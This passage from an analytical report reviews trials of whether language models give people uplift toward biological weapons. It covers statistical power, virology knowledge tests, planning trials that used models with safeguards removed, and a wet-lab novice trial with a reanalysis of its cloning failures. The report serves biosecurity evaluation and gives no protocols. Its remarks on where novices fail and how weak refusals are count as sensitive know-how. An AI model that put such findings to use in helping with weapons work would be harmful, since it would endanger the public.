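- The difference between the groups has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of about 5.2 percentage points.
- To be significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.645 standard errors, or about 8.6 points.
- For 80% of trials to pass that mark, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or about 4.3 points.

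Together these add up to about 13 points, so the trial could be expected to detect an effect reliably only if AI raised the success rate from 5% to about 18%, more than tripling it. If AI doubled the rate to 10%, the trial would miss the effect about two times in three. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take roughly 340 people per group.

How small an effect a trial can detect depends heavily on the success rate without AI. If half the comparison group succeeded, 75 people per group would be enough to detect a rise to 70%, which is only 1.4 times as high. A very hard task may be more realistic, but if almost everyone fails, there are few successes to compare.

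Hong and colleagues designed their trial to have 90% statistical power, assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. But fewer than 7% of the comparison group completed the core tasks, which reduced the trial's power. The researchers later calculated that it was about 36% if AI doubled the odds of success, and 73% if AI tripled them. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, also notes that high failure rates in both groups weakened the trial.

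A trial that finds no significant difference may therefore still have missed a real one. The upper end of the confidence interval is more useful for judging safety, because it is the largest uplift compatible with the data. Researchers who want to show that uplift is small could decide beforehand how much would be worrying, then check whether the whole interval falls below that.

Requiring stronger evidence also makes a real effect easier to miss. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a 0.5% significance threshold for new claims that AI causes an effect, to avoid false alarms. With a two-sided test at that level, the invented trial would need a success rate of about 27% in the AI group to have 80% power. The strict threshold makes sense when a company claims its product helps people, but in a safety test a missed danger may be worse than a false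 alarm.

### What Peppin and colleagues asked for

A 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues found only four studies in which people used LLMs to gather information or plan an attack. Soice and colleagues worked with small groups of students and did not compare them with people using only the internet. RAND's trial, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's, with 100, both made that comparison. Anthropic also compared its model with the internet but did not report how many people took part. None of the four studies tested whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

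Peppin and colleagues called for experiments with "clear control variables and high-ecological validity", meaning that the groups should differ only in what is being tested and the conditions should resemble real life. They also wanted researchers to study the whole chain, from obtaining materials to releasing a weapon.

Of the later trials, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to a complete design. It had random assignment, an enforced baseline and blind assessment, and participants did physical work over several weeks, but it did not cover the whole chain of steps to a bioweapon. Zhang and colleagues included an internet-only comparison and gave participants more realistic amounts of time and a choice of models, but they enforced the baseline less strictly and tested only computer work. Reflection's trial had neither an internet-only comparison nor laboratory work,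 though the company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

The two demands also conflict, since blocking forums and email makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic. No ethical trial could test the whole chain, so analysts will have to combine evidence about separate steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that results from written, computer and laboratory studies are not directly comparable, which makes combining them harder.

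Time and money also limit what researchers can do. *BioTIER* describes uplift trials as too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* notes that ethical review, experiments and analysis can take weeks to months, while the models keep changing. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February. By then, companies had released newer models.

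### Publishing the methods without the hazards

Other scientists can check a trial only if they know what the researchers did, but a full account could be dangerous. Readers can use a detailed marking guide to learn what a good attack plan contains, and a list of the steps where novices failed shows them which steps to seek help with.

Ho and Berg found that companies' reports often left out much more than this. In a trial with Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic reported an internet-only score of 25% and treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant added risk. That improvement would mean a score of 125%, but Anthropic did not state in its report whether scores could exceed 100%. Revealing the range of a score would hardly help an attacker. Ho and Berg also point out that companies have an incentive to test too little or to underreport dangerous abilities, since a worrying result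 could force them to add restrictions.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies leave sensitive details out of public reports, share them with an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement. Their standard is mainly for tests of models alone, but the same arrangement could work for uplift trials. Readers would still have to trust the independent body's judgement, and the body would need enough time and expertise to examine the trial.

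Much of what readers need to judge a trial is harmless to publish, including how many people took part, how the researchers assigned them and how wide the confidence intervals are. Hong and colleagues published this information and their analysis code after an advisory board considered the risks of publication. Two funders had one representative each on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body. The researchers say the funders were consulted on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. Because the plan and code are public, outsiders can check the statistical analysis.

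## What knowledge tests and written-task trials found

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on question-and-answer tests of the model alone. Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' evaluations in June 2025 and found that these tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

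The Virology Capabilities Test is the hardest of the widely used tests. SecureBio's 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and many include an image. Each lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, using the internet but not LLMs or help from colleagues.

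Strict marking helps explain why experts scored only 22%. Suppose a question has five statements, and judgements of each are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right only 22% of the time, while someone who does so 90% of the time gets it right 59% of the time. A modest difference in knowledge can therefore produce a large difference in score.

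By April 2025 the leading model had outscored 94% of the virologists. In the newest results, which Anthropic reported in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, Mythos 5 59% and Opus 5 55%. All three scored more than twice the expert average, but their order means little, because Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 56% under the test method Anthropic used until recently. Claude Mythos Preview, released earlier in 2026, had already scored 57%. Scores may have stopped rising because the models have stopped improving at this kind of problem, or because the remaining questions are unusually hard or have disputable answers.

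Marking also affects scores on longer tests. Mythos Preview scored 81% and 94% on two tasks that ask an AI agent to work through a virology project on a computer, and the newer Mythos 5 scored 77% and 91%. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn marks. It did not think Mythos 5 was less capable. The company also plans to retire an automated test of DNA design. It doubts that the scores show whether a design would work, because the marking can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would fail in a laboratory.

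### What a high score leaves out

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out so much of the real task.

They think the Virology Capabilities Test is much more informative than two other common tests. In part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the model must find an error inserted into a published laboratory method, but an attacker could simply read the correct version. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark covers hazardous topics, but many of its questions resemble those in a science quiz. By mid-2025 the leading models were close to the maximum score on both, so neither could measure much further progress.

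Even the virology test doesn't address two of the sceptics' main objections: laboratory work needs physical skills that people learn by doing, and making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The test also gives the model a clear description of the problem, whereas a novice in a laboratory would have to notice that something had gone wrong and work out which details to report.

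Ho and Berg only partly accept the sceptics' objections. They point out that expert virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the existing evaluations are not strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but do make the possibility hard to rule out. A sceptic who wants proof of danger and a worried developer who wants proof of safety could both accept this and still disagree about what to do.

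A model's own score could also overstate or understate what its users can do. People might get further than a single answer would take them by asking follow-up questions and comparing several models, but they can also ask the wrong question or reject good advice.

### The first comparisons with the internet

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) was a red-team study, in which participants played attackers. Its 45 participants worked in teams of three, and 12 of the 15 teams made up the main comparison. For each of four fictional scenarios, one team planned an attack using only the internet, a second also had an LLM, and a third had the internet and a different LLM. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts then scored how biologically and operationally feasible the plans were.

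The scores did not differ significantly. Teams with one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did slightly better. All the plans had major flaws. But with only four teams in each condition, the study could have missed a substantial effect. The models also had their safeguards on and refused some requests, so the result reflects the help available from the public products of 2023 more than what the models could do without them.

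OpenAI ran a larger study with individuals, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, completed five written tasks, each covering a different stage of an attack. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Specialists from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

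Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, or how much of the necessary detail an answer included, experts scored 0.82 points higher and students 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

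OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The experts gained more from AI than the students did, but the difference could have come from their training, from the missing safeguards or from chance. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

The apparent gain in completeness scores may also be partly due to a difference in note-taking. Chatbots write long answers, while someone using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down.

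GPT-4 didn't save time either. Participants took roughly 20 to 30 minutes per task with or without it. They had five hours in total, but the typical participant finished in about three, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. Most had evidently decided their answers were good enough, whereas a determined attacker might have kept going. OpenAI also found from participants' search histories that detailed technical material was easier to find online than it had expected, which left less for GPT-4 to add.

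Meta reported a similar result in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack, and those with Llama 3 did not do significantly better than those with the internet alone.

### Anthropic's planning trial of 2025

A 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 found a much larger effect. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic recruited 8 to 10 people per group through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

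The system card for Opus 4, the document on the model's abilities and risks that Anthropic published at launch, reported that the group with the model scored on average 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group. The internet-only group scored 25%, so the group with Opus 4 must have scored about 63%. Anthropic also reported that the Opus 4 group's plans contained substantially fewer critical failures.

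The groups were small, but one or two unusually able people probably couldn't account for a gap of 38 percentage points. In a group of nine, one person who scored 100% instead of 25% would raise the average by only about 8 points. A bigger uncertainty is how much a better plan on paper would help someone carry out an attack. Participants planned only one part of an attack and didn't have to obtain anything. Anthropic itself calls written trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out practical know-how, access to materials and persistence.

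Few other developers were running such trials. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta had studied models that were out of date by then.

### Novices on eight sets of problems

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published results for 57 novices on a much wider range of problems. Their eight task sets included questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, as well as two similar tests, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. The other sets included longer research questions, two groups of coding and design tasks, and some questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems.

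Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate overall than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also report that accuracy, adjusted for variability, rose from about 5% to over 17%. These figures seem inconsistent, because 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%.

The explanation appears to be that 4.16 is an odds ratio, as are the figures in the interval. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. From the same starting point, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its starting level, and even the low end of the interval implies it more than doubled.

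The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| One of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

On another of the coding tasks, neither group scored any points at all.

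People with LLMs did better on every task set except Long-Form Virology, for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If they are right, LLMs may have helped on the other tasks more by finding relevant knowledge than by interpreting it. But only about 15 people attempted Long-Form Virology, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for its last part, so the result is weak evidence for any explanation.

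Novices with LLMs also beat the expert average on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had expert scores. They scored 27.7% on the virology test against the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on the human pathogen test against 31.0%. The experts did better on molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The comparison somewhat favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. But the extra time can't be the main reason for the novices' high scores, since novices without LLMs had just as long and scored only 5.1% on the virology test.

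### When the model did better alone

On most of the task sets with available data, the best model alone outscored the novices who had LLMs. In molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49.2%, so novices could have nearly doubled their score of 25.3% by copying the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues think that many participants relied on the models too little or used them badly. In their written comments, 83% described trying to verify a model's output, and about half expressed uncertainty when models gave conflicting answers.

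Checking a model's answers is generally sensible, but a novice may reject a right answer as easily as a wrong one. Someone who learned to defer to the best model might get more uplift than these participants did. Deferring would be riskier in a laboratory, where a mistake could ruin weeks of work.

Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception. Novices with LLMs scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. However, some of the advantage may have come from finding the answers online. The researchers stopped using the test early because a few participants had found questions from it posted there in full.

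LLMs also made people more confident, sometimes without good reason. Novices with LLMs who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right only about 45% of the time. Equally confident novices without LLMs were right about 35% of the time, so the models did improve people's judgement of their own answers.

### How far the novice results can be trusted

The researchers assigned just over 200 written questions to ten people, with most questions going to two people each, for a total of about 390 attempts. That is enough to show that these ten people did much better with LLMs, but not how much the benefit varies among novices in general. Two participants with a talent for using chatbots could have influenced about a fifth of the answers.

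The overall figure of 4.16 also mixes two kinds of comparison, because those ten people worked both with and without LLMs, while each of the 47 programmers did only one or the other. The two groups did different tasks, so if uplift was larger on coding than on written questions, this study can't show whether the tasks or the people were responsible.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, which goes further than the evidence. An AI system produced the figure by analyzing what participants wrote, so anyone who didn't mention a problem counted as having had none. Many of the questions were ordinary enough that a safeguard might never have applied. The system also identified LLM refusals in the comments of 22% of people in the internet-only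 condition, who were not supposed to be using LLMs, which suggests that it made mistakes. The published percentages fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 people, so the analysis probably counted some of them more than once.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain the main result. The gains appeared on seven of the eight task sets and in both groups. On several tests, the novices' scores rose from near the bottom of the scale to above the experts' average. The size of the effect in a wider population is much less certain than its direction.

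### Trials with experts in 2026

Anthropic's later trials mostly involved people with doctorates. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with no background in weapons or defence to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. They had 16 working hours over three days. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

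The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those from the internet-only group. They still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 in those written with Opus 4.6. The best had two, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures when it did the task alone in five runs, so the biologists added little or nothing to the model's own performance.

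A protocol with four fatal errors fails, as does one with seven, so having fewer errors helps only if someone then finds and fixes the rest. If a novice has a 50% chance of catching each error, the chance of catching all of them is about 6% with four errors and 0.8% with seven. An expert who catches 90% of errors would catch all of them about 66% of the time with four and 48% with seven. Going from seven errors to four therefore raises the novice's chance by a larger ratio, but the expert's by more percentage points.

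The trial also shows how noisy results from small groups can be. In an earlier round, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than people who later used Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours of work, which may have helped, but chance could also explain the difference.

In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. More than a dozen specialists also tested Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Several said it helped most with the subjects they knew least about, but one warned that people may simply fail to notice mistakes outside their own field.

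In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, the strongest sign that the model could make up for missing specialist knowledge came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using LLMs, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

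If all six teams had been equally good, however, generalists would have taken both top places by chance one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how much better anyone did with it. The estimate of 40 to 95 days was the graders' judgement, since nobody attempted the task without AI.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better than the generalists. Graders still couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The two exercises suggest that when both groups use these models, specialists have at most a small advantage over generalists on written tasks.

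Results were weaker for attack planning. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced LLM user, planned a catastrophic scenario with Mythos 5. They rated its uplift as moderate to high at most stages, but lower for acquiring and producing the weapon. Every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic does not describe an internet-only group for comparison in this trial.

Testers found that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both tended to produce over-complicated designs and to present guesses as confidently as facts. Some of the figures Mythos 5.1 gave were also guesses, though one group of testers found that its responses challenged weak ideas. Users who knew how to question its recommendations caught more of its errors, while other users kept them in their work. This supports the view that experts can get more out of the same model than novices can, although Anthropic did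 not directly compare the two groups in a trial.

### Why the results changed after 2024

The RAND and OpenAI studies found no significant uplift, but Anthropic's planning trial and Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift. Anthropic attributes the difference between its result and RAND's to the leading models becoming much more capable between late 2023 and mid-2025. The virology test supports this explanation, since Claude's score rose from below the expert average to well above it within a year.

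The studies differed in other ways that would tend to raise the measured uplift. RAND's teams had to work around refusals, while Anthropic's participants used Claude without safeguards. OpenAI switched off GPT-4's browsing and other tools for security reasons, but participants in the 2026 study could ask a research tool to search the web and write a detailed report. They could also spend hours on a question that OpenAI's participants would have answered in 30 minutes.

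The tasks and participants also differed. OpenAI's participants had all studied biology and could find much of what they needed online. Zhang and colleagues tested people with little or no biology training, using questions that SecureBio and others had designed to be hard to answer by searching. The internet-only group scored close to zero on some of these tests, which left far more room for improvement.

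Scoring also affects how large an improvement looks. OpenAI gave partial credit on a 10-point scale, so a modest improvement appeared as a fraction of a point. Most of the written tests in the later study gave credit only for a completely correct answer, which can turn a modest improvement in knowledge into a large ratio, as the example with five statements showed.

Better models are probably the main reason for the change, but the published trials can't show how much of the change is due to the models, because no two trials used the same tasks, people and rules. Researchers could find out by repeating OpenAI's 2024 study with three groups, one with the internet alone, one with the original GPT-4 and one with a current model. If GPT-4 again added little and the current model added a lot, better models would be the clear explanation.

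### Why 4.16 times the accuracy is not 4.16 times the risk

Zhang and colleagues measured how often people answered questions correctly, but the risk of an attack depends on much more than that. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, which is less than the reported figure of 4.16 because that figure refers to the odds of a correct answer.

The baseline was also specific to the test. Novices without LLMs answered about 5% of the questions correctly, with at most a few hours for the written ones. An attacker could spend months on a single problem and might eventually solve it with a search engine or by trial and error. If 60% of attackers would solve it without AI and 70% with AI, AI would make success only about 1.2 times as likely, though it would still save them time.

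The ratio could also be larger than in the test. Suppose an attacker needs five separate answers, all of them correct, and AI raises the chance of getting each one from 5% to 17.5%. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting all five rises from about 1 in 3.2 million to 1 in 6,100, which is more than 500 times as high but still very small. Test scores alone can't show whether an attack is more like this example or the one in which the attacker has months to find a single answer.

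An average test score counts every question equally, but help with many easy problems may matter less to an attacker than help with the hardest one. The expert trials give a better idea of how much the help matters in practice, because their graders looked specifically for errors that would ruin the whole plan, and repeatedly found them.

A novice who knows the right answer may also be unable to carry out the work. Hong and colleagues, who tested novices in a real laboratory, describe a gap between how well models do on computer-based biology tests and how much they help novices in practice.

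## What trials in the laboratory found

The evidence for that gap comes mainly from the trial Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of the 153 novices, 77 could use LLMs and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions offered over eight weeks, or close to 150 hours in the laboratory.

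The five harmless tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA (a molecule related to DNA) in a sample. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence.

### The main result

Five people in the internet-only group completed the core sequence (6.6%), compared with four in the LLM group (5.2%). A difference of one person is very weak evidence about whether LLMs help or hinder. The 95% confidence interval runs from a completion rate 9.9 percentage points lower with LLMs to one 6.9 points higher.

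That interval means LLMs might have made completion up to 2.6 times as likely, which isn't very reassuring. But it excludes the absolute gain that experts and superforecasters predicted before they saw the results. They expected 12% to finish without LLMs and 27% with them. That gain of 15 percentage points is more than twice the largest gain in the interval.

Luca Righetti, a senior member of the research team, wrote in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, that the trial also helped settle a disagreement among specialists about how much novices can do without AI.

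Hong and colleagues published most of their results for each task as differences and ratios, so most of the success rates below are calculated from those figures.

| Task | Internet only | With LLMs | Difference in percentage points | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 | 0.752 |
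| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 | 0.290 |
| Whole core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.759 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to LLMs if they made no difference. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences reached the usual 5% threshold for significance.

Cloning and virus production were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for 58.5% of the internet-only group to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but the actual figures were about 18% and 12%. Their estimate for cell culture, 53%, was close. More than half of the internet-only group learned this skill from public sources alone, though biologists usually learn it from a mentor.

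In all, 23 novices produced the harmless virus, nine of them without LLMs. Righetti told Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded. That is a fair point about what novices can do without LLMs, although the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

The same people tended to succeed at more than one task. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had finished the core sequence. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, only about two people in each group would have finished. Analysts therefore can't simply multiply the success rates of separate steps to estimate how many people would complete them all.

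General reasoning ability may be part of the explanation. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had almost twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture, whereas prior biology experience made no clear difference. The participants who took the test averaged about 115, compared with 100 in the general population. Novices drawn from the whole population might have done worse, with or without LLMs.

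### Planned and later analyses

Some of the more encouraging results for LLMs come from analyses that the researchers added later. This matters because people who have already seen their data can, without meaning to, choose the method that makes a pattern look strongest. The analyses fall into three groups:

- Before the trial began, the researchers registered the main outcome and their decision to test only for improvement. They also set a milestone for each task, to record partial progress.
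- After the trial began, but before they knew who was in which group, they registered a full statistical plan. It covered success on each task, the time people took, and most comparisons between different kinds of participant. It also replaced their original statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes.
- After seeing the results, they built a model that pooled all five tasks. They also explored progress in finer detail by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps.

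The strongest sign of a benefit is the cell culture result, which comes from the planned analyses. Among all participants, it narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). The researchers had also planned a supporting analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, in which 79.7% succeeded with LLMs and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). Each group still had 64 people, so unequal dropout rates can't explain this result, but it could still reflect differences in who quit.

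Even this result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested four tasks separately and did not tighten the significance threshold to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. They argued that an adjustment would be too strict because each task involved a distinct skill. A simple correction for four tests would have required a P value below 0.0125.

The LLM group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, with a confidence interval of roughly one to 11 days. People who succeeded typically needed three attempts with LLMs and four without. For measuring liquids, they needed five with LLMs and eight without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes results like these as directional signs of a modest benefit, and says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

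### The 1.4-fold estimate

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues used the pooled model to get more information from the results. It assumes that the effect of LLMs varies between tasks but clusters around an average, so results from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes. The model also allows for some people being better than others at all the tasks.

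The model's central estimate is that LLMs make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task without an LLM, the central estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with one, with an interval of about 15% to 52%. The model gives a probability of about 86% that LLMs help at all.

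For the core sequence, the statistical model's estimate is 1.32, even though fewer people in the LLM group completed it. The estimate favours the LLM group partly because the model draws on tasks where LLM users did better. Whether that is reasonable depends on how similar the tasks are, and participants' conversations with the LLMs suggest an important difference. People readily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but cloning required the LLMs to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials, which they often got wrong. An average across tasks where the LLMs gave good advice and tasks where they gave bad advice may not describe either kind well.

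Hong and colleagues conclude that their data probably rule out effects larger than 2.6-fold on a typical task. This is a useful upper limit for the models of mid-2025, but it applies to a single task, and smaller gains can add up over a project with several steps.

### How far people got

A larger share of participants reached the planned milestone with LLMs than without them in cell culture (75.3% against 64.5%), cloning (28.6% against 23.7%) and measuring RNA (18.2% against 9.2%). In virus production, the shares were almost the same. None of these differences was statistically significant.

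The milestones were also imperfect measures of progress. In virus production, 14 people in the LLM group passed the task but only ten reached its milestone. This was possible because the two measured different things. Most of the milestones also came late in a task, so they captured early progress poorly.

The exploratory breakdown looked more favourable to LLMs. At all but one of the 22 steps, the final step of cloning, a larger share of the LLM group had got that far. In separate models of the four tasks, the probability that LLM users tended to get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

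The 22 steps aren't separate tests, so 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who starts a task and keeps going counts at every step they reach, so a lead at the beginning can carry through to the end. The same people also did all four tasks. The probabilities from the models better reflect the strength of the evidence, which is moderate.

Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. That seems plausible for cell culture, where the LLM group stayed ahead to the end. It is less convincing for cloning, where the LLM group led at every step except the last, where it had 12 successes to the other group's 14. A longer trial could show whether participants who fell short were close to succeeding or had reached a step they couldn't get past.

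### Why YouTube came first

Participants with LLMs sent about 23 prompts a day, used LLMs more than any single website, and did fewer web searches than the other group. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

In the LLM group, this ranking compared YouTube with each LLM separately, so votes may have split among models from the three companies people could choose from. Still, video might help more because a viewer can see how someone holds an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may convey such tacit knowledge better than text does. Both groups had the same videos, so any know-how people gained from them was part of the baseline and not something AI added.

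Between the second week and the eighth, LLM users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped. The groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the researchers think the LLM users were reacting to the models' shortcomings rather than to the difficulty of the work.

Heavy users of the LLMs did no better at cell culture than light users. Usage ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, the short chunks of text that LLMs process. This is some evidence against the idea that more use would have helped, but it isn't conclusive, because participants decided how much to ask. Those whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask questions, which could hide a real benefit.

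The number of images people uploaded didn't predict success either. The researchers could count uploads only for OpenAI's and Google's models, so the 40% recorded as never uploading an image may include people who uploaded them only to Claude.

### What went wrong in the cloning task

The trial did not establish why LLMs didn't help more. The novices may have received good advice but lacked the manual skill to use it, or the advice may have been bad. To find out, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. This joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, published in November 2026, focused on the cloning task.

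Before starting the laboratory work for that task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and the right method for joining them. A person can work out both on a computer, so this step should have been easy for an LLM to help with.

In the original analysis, it seemed to have done so. Of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials, 56 appeared to have requested the correct ones. Only 12 then succeeded, which suggested that most of the others had failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, of which the correct ones were only some. When the analysts checked what people had actually used in their last attempt, the picture changed. The 77 members of the LLM group divided as follows:

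- 17 never requested materials.
- 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA.
- 4 used the right pieces but the wrong method.
- 17 had a workable plan but did not succeed in the laboratory.
- 12 succeeded.

So only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41% at the hands-on stage, compared with 21% under the original count. Almost half of the 65 people who failed had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were.

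Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of this to wrong advice. They found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models performed much worse with badly written prompts. They expect trials with newer models could show more uplift.

It is hard to say how much better the LLM group would have done with good plans. If all 31 people with unworkable plans had instead received good ones, and 41% of them had succeeded, the group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. Its success rate would have been 32%, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

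The recount covers only the LLM group, so its meaning depends partly on how many of the 76 people in the internet-only group also chose the wrong pieces of DNA. If a similar number did, the choice was hard for novices and the models failed to make it easier. If far fewer did, bad advice may have left LLM users worse off than people who had to work out the answer themselves. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the same lenient count that the reanalysis corrected. The internet-only group's notebooks would need the same check before anyone could compare the two groups' plans.

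No one has yet shown that the better advice from newer models leads to better results in a laboratory. A 2026 model can correctly answer a question that a 2025 model failed, but a novice still has to ask the question, accept the answer and carry out the work. Seventeen of the 29 people with workable plans did not succeed, so many novices would probably not have succeeded within the eight weeks even with good planning advice.

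SecureBio has taken a side in the wider dispute. Nine days before the reanalysis appeared, it posted *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. That is a reason for a second team to judge how many of the errors came from the models and how many from the way people used them. It doesn't undermine the counts, which come from written records of what participants used.

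The reanalysis weakens the popular claim that the trial proved manual skill is the main barrier, but it doesn't show that manual skill is unimportant.

### The ten-person study at Los Alamos

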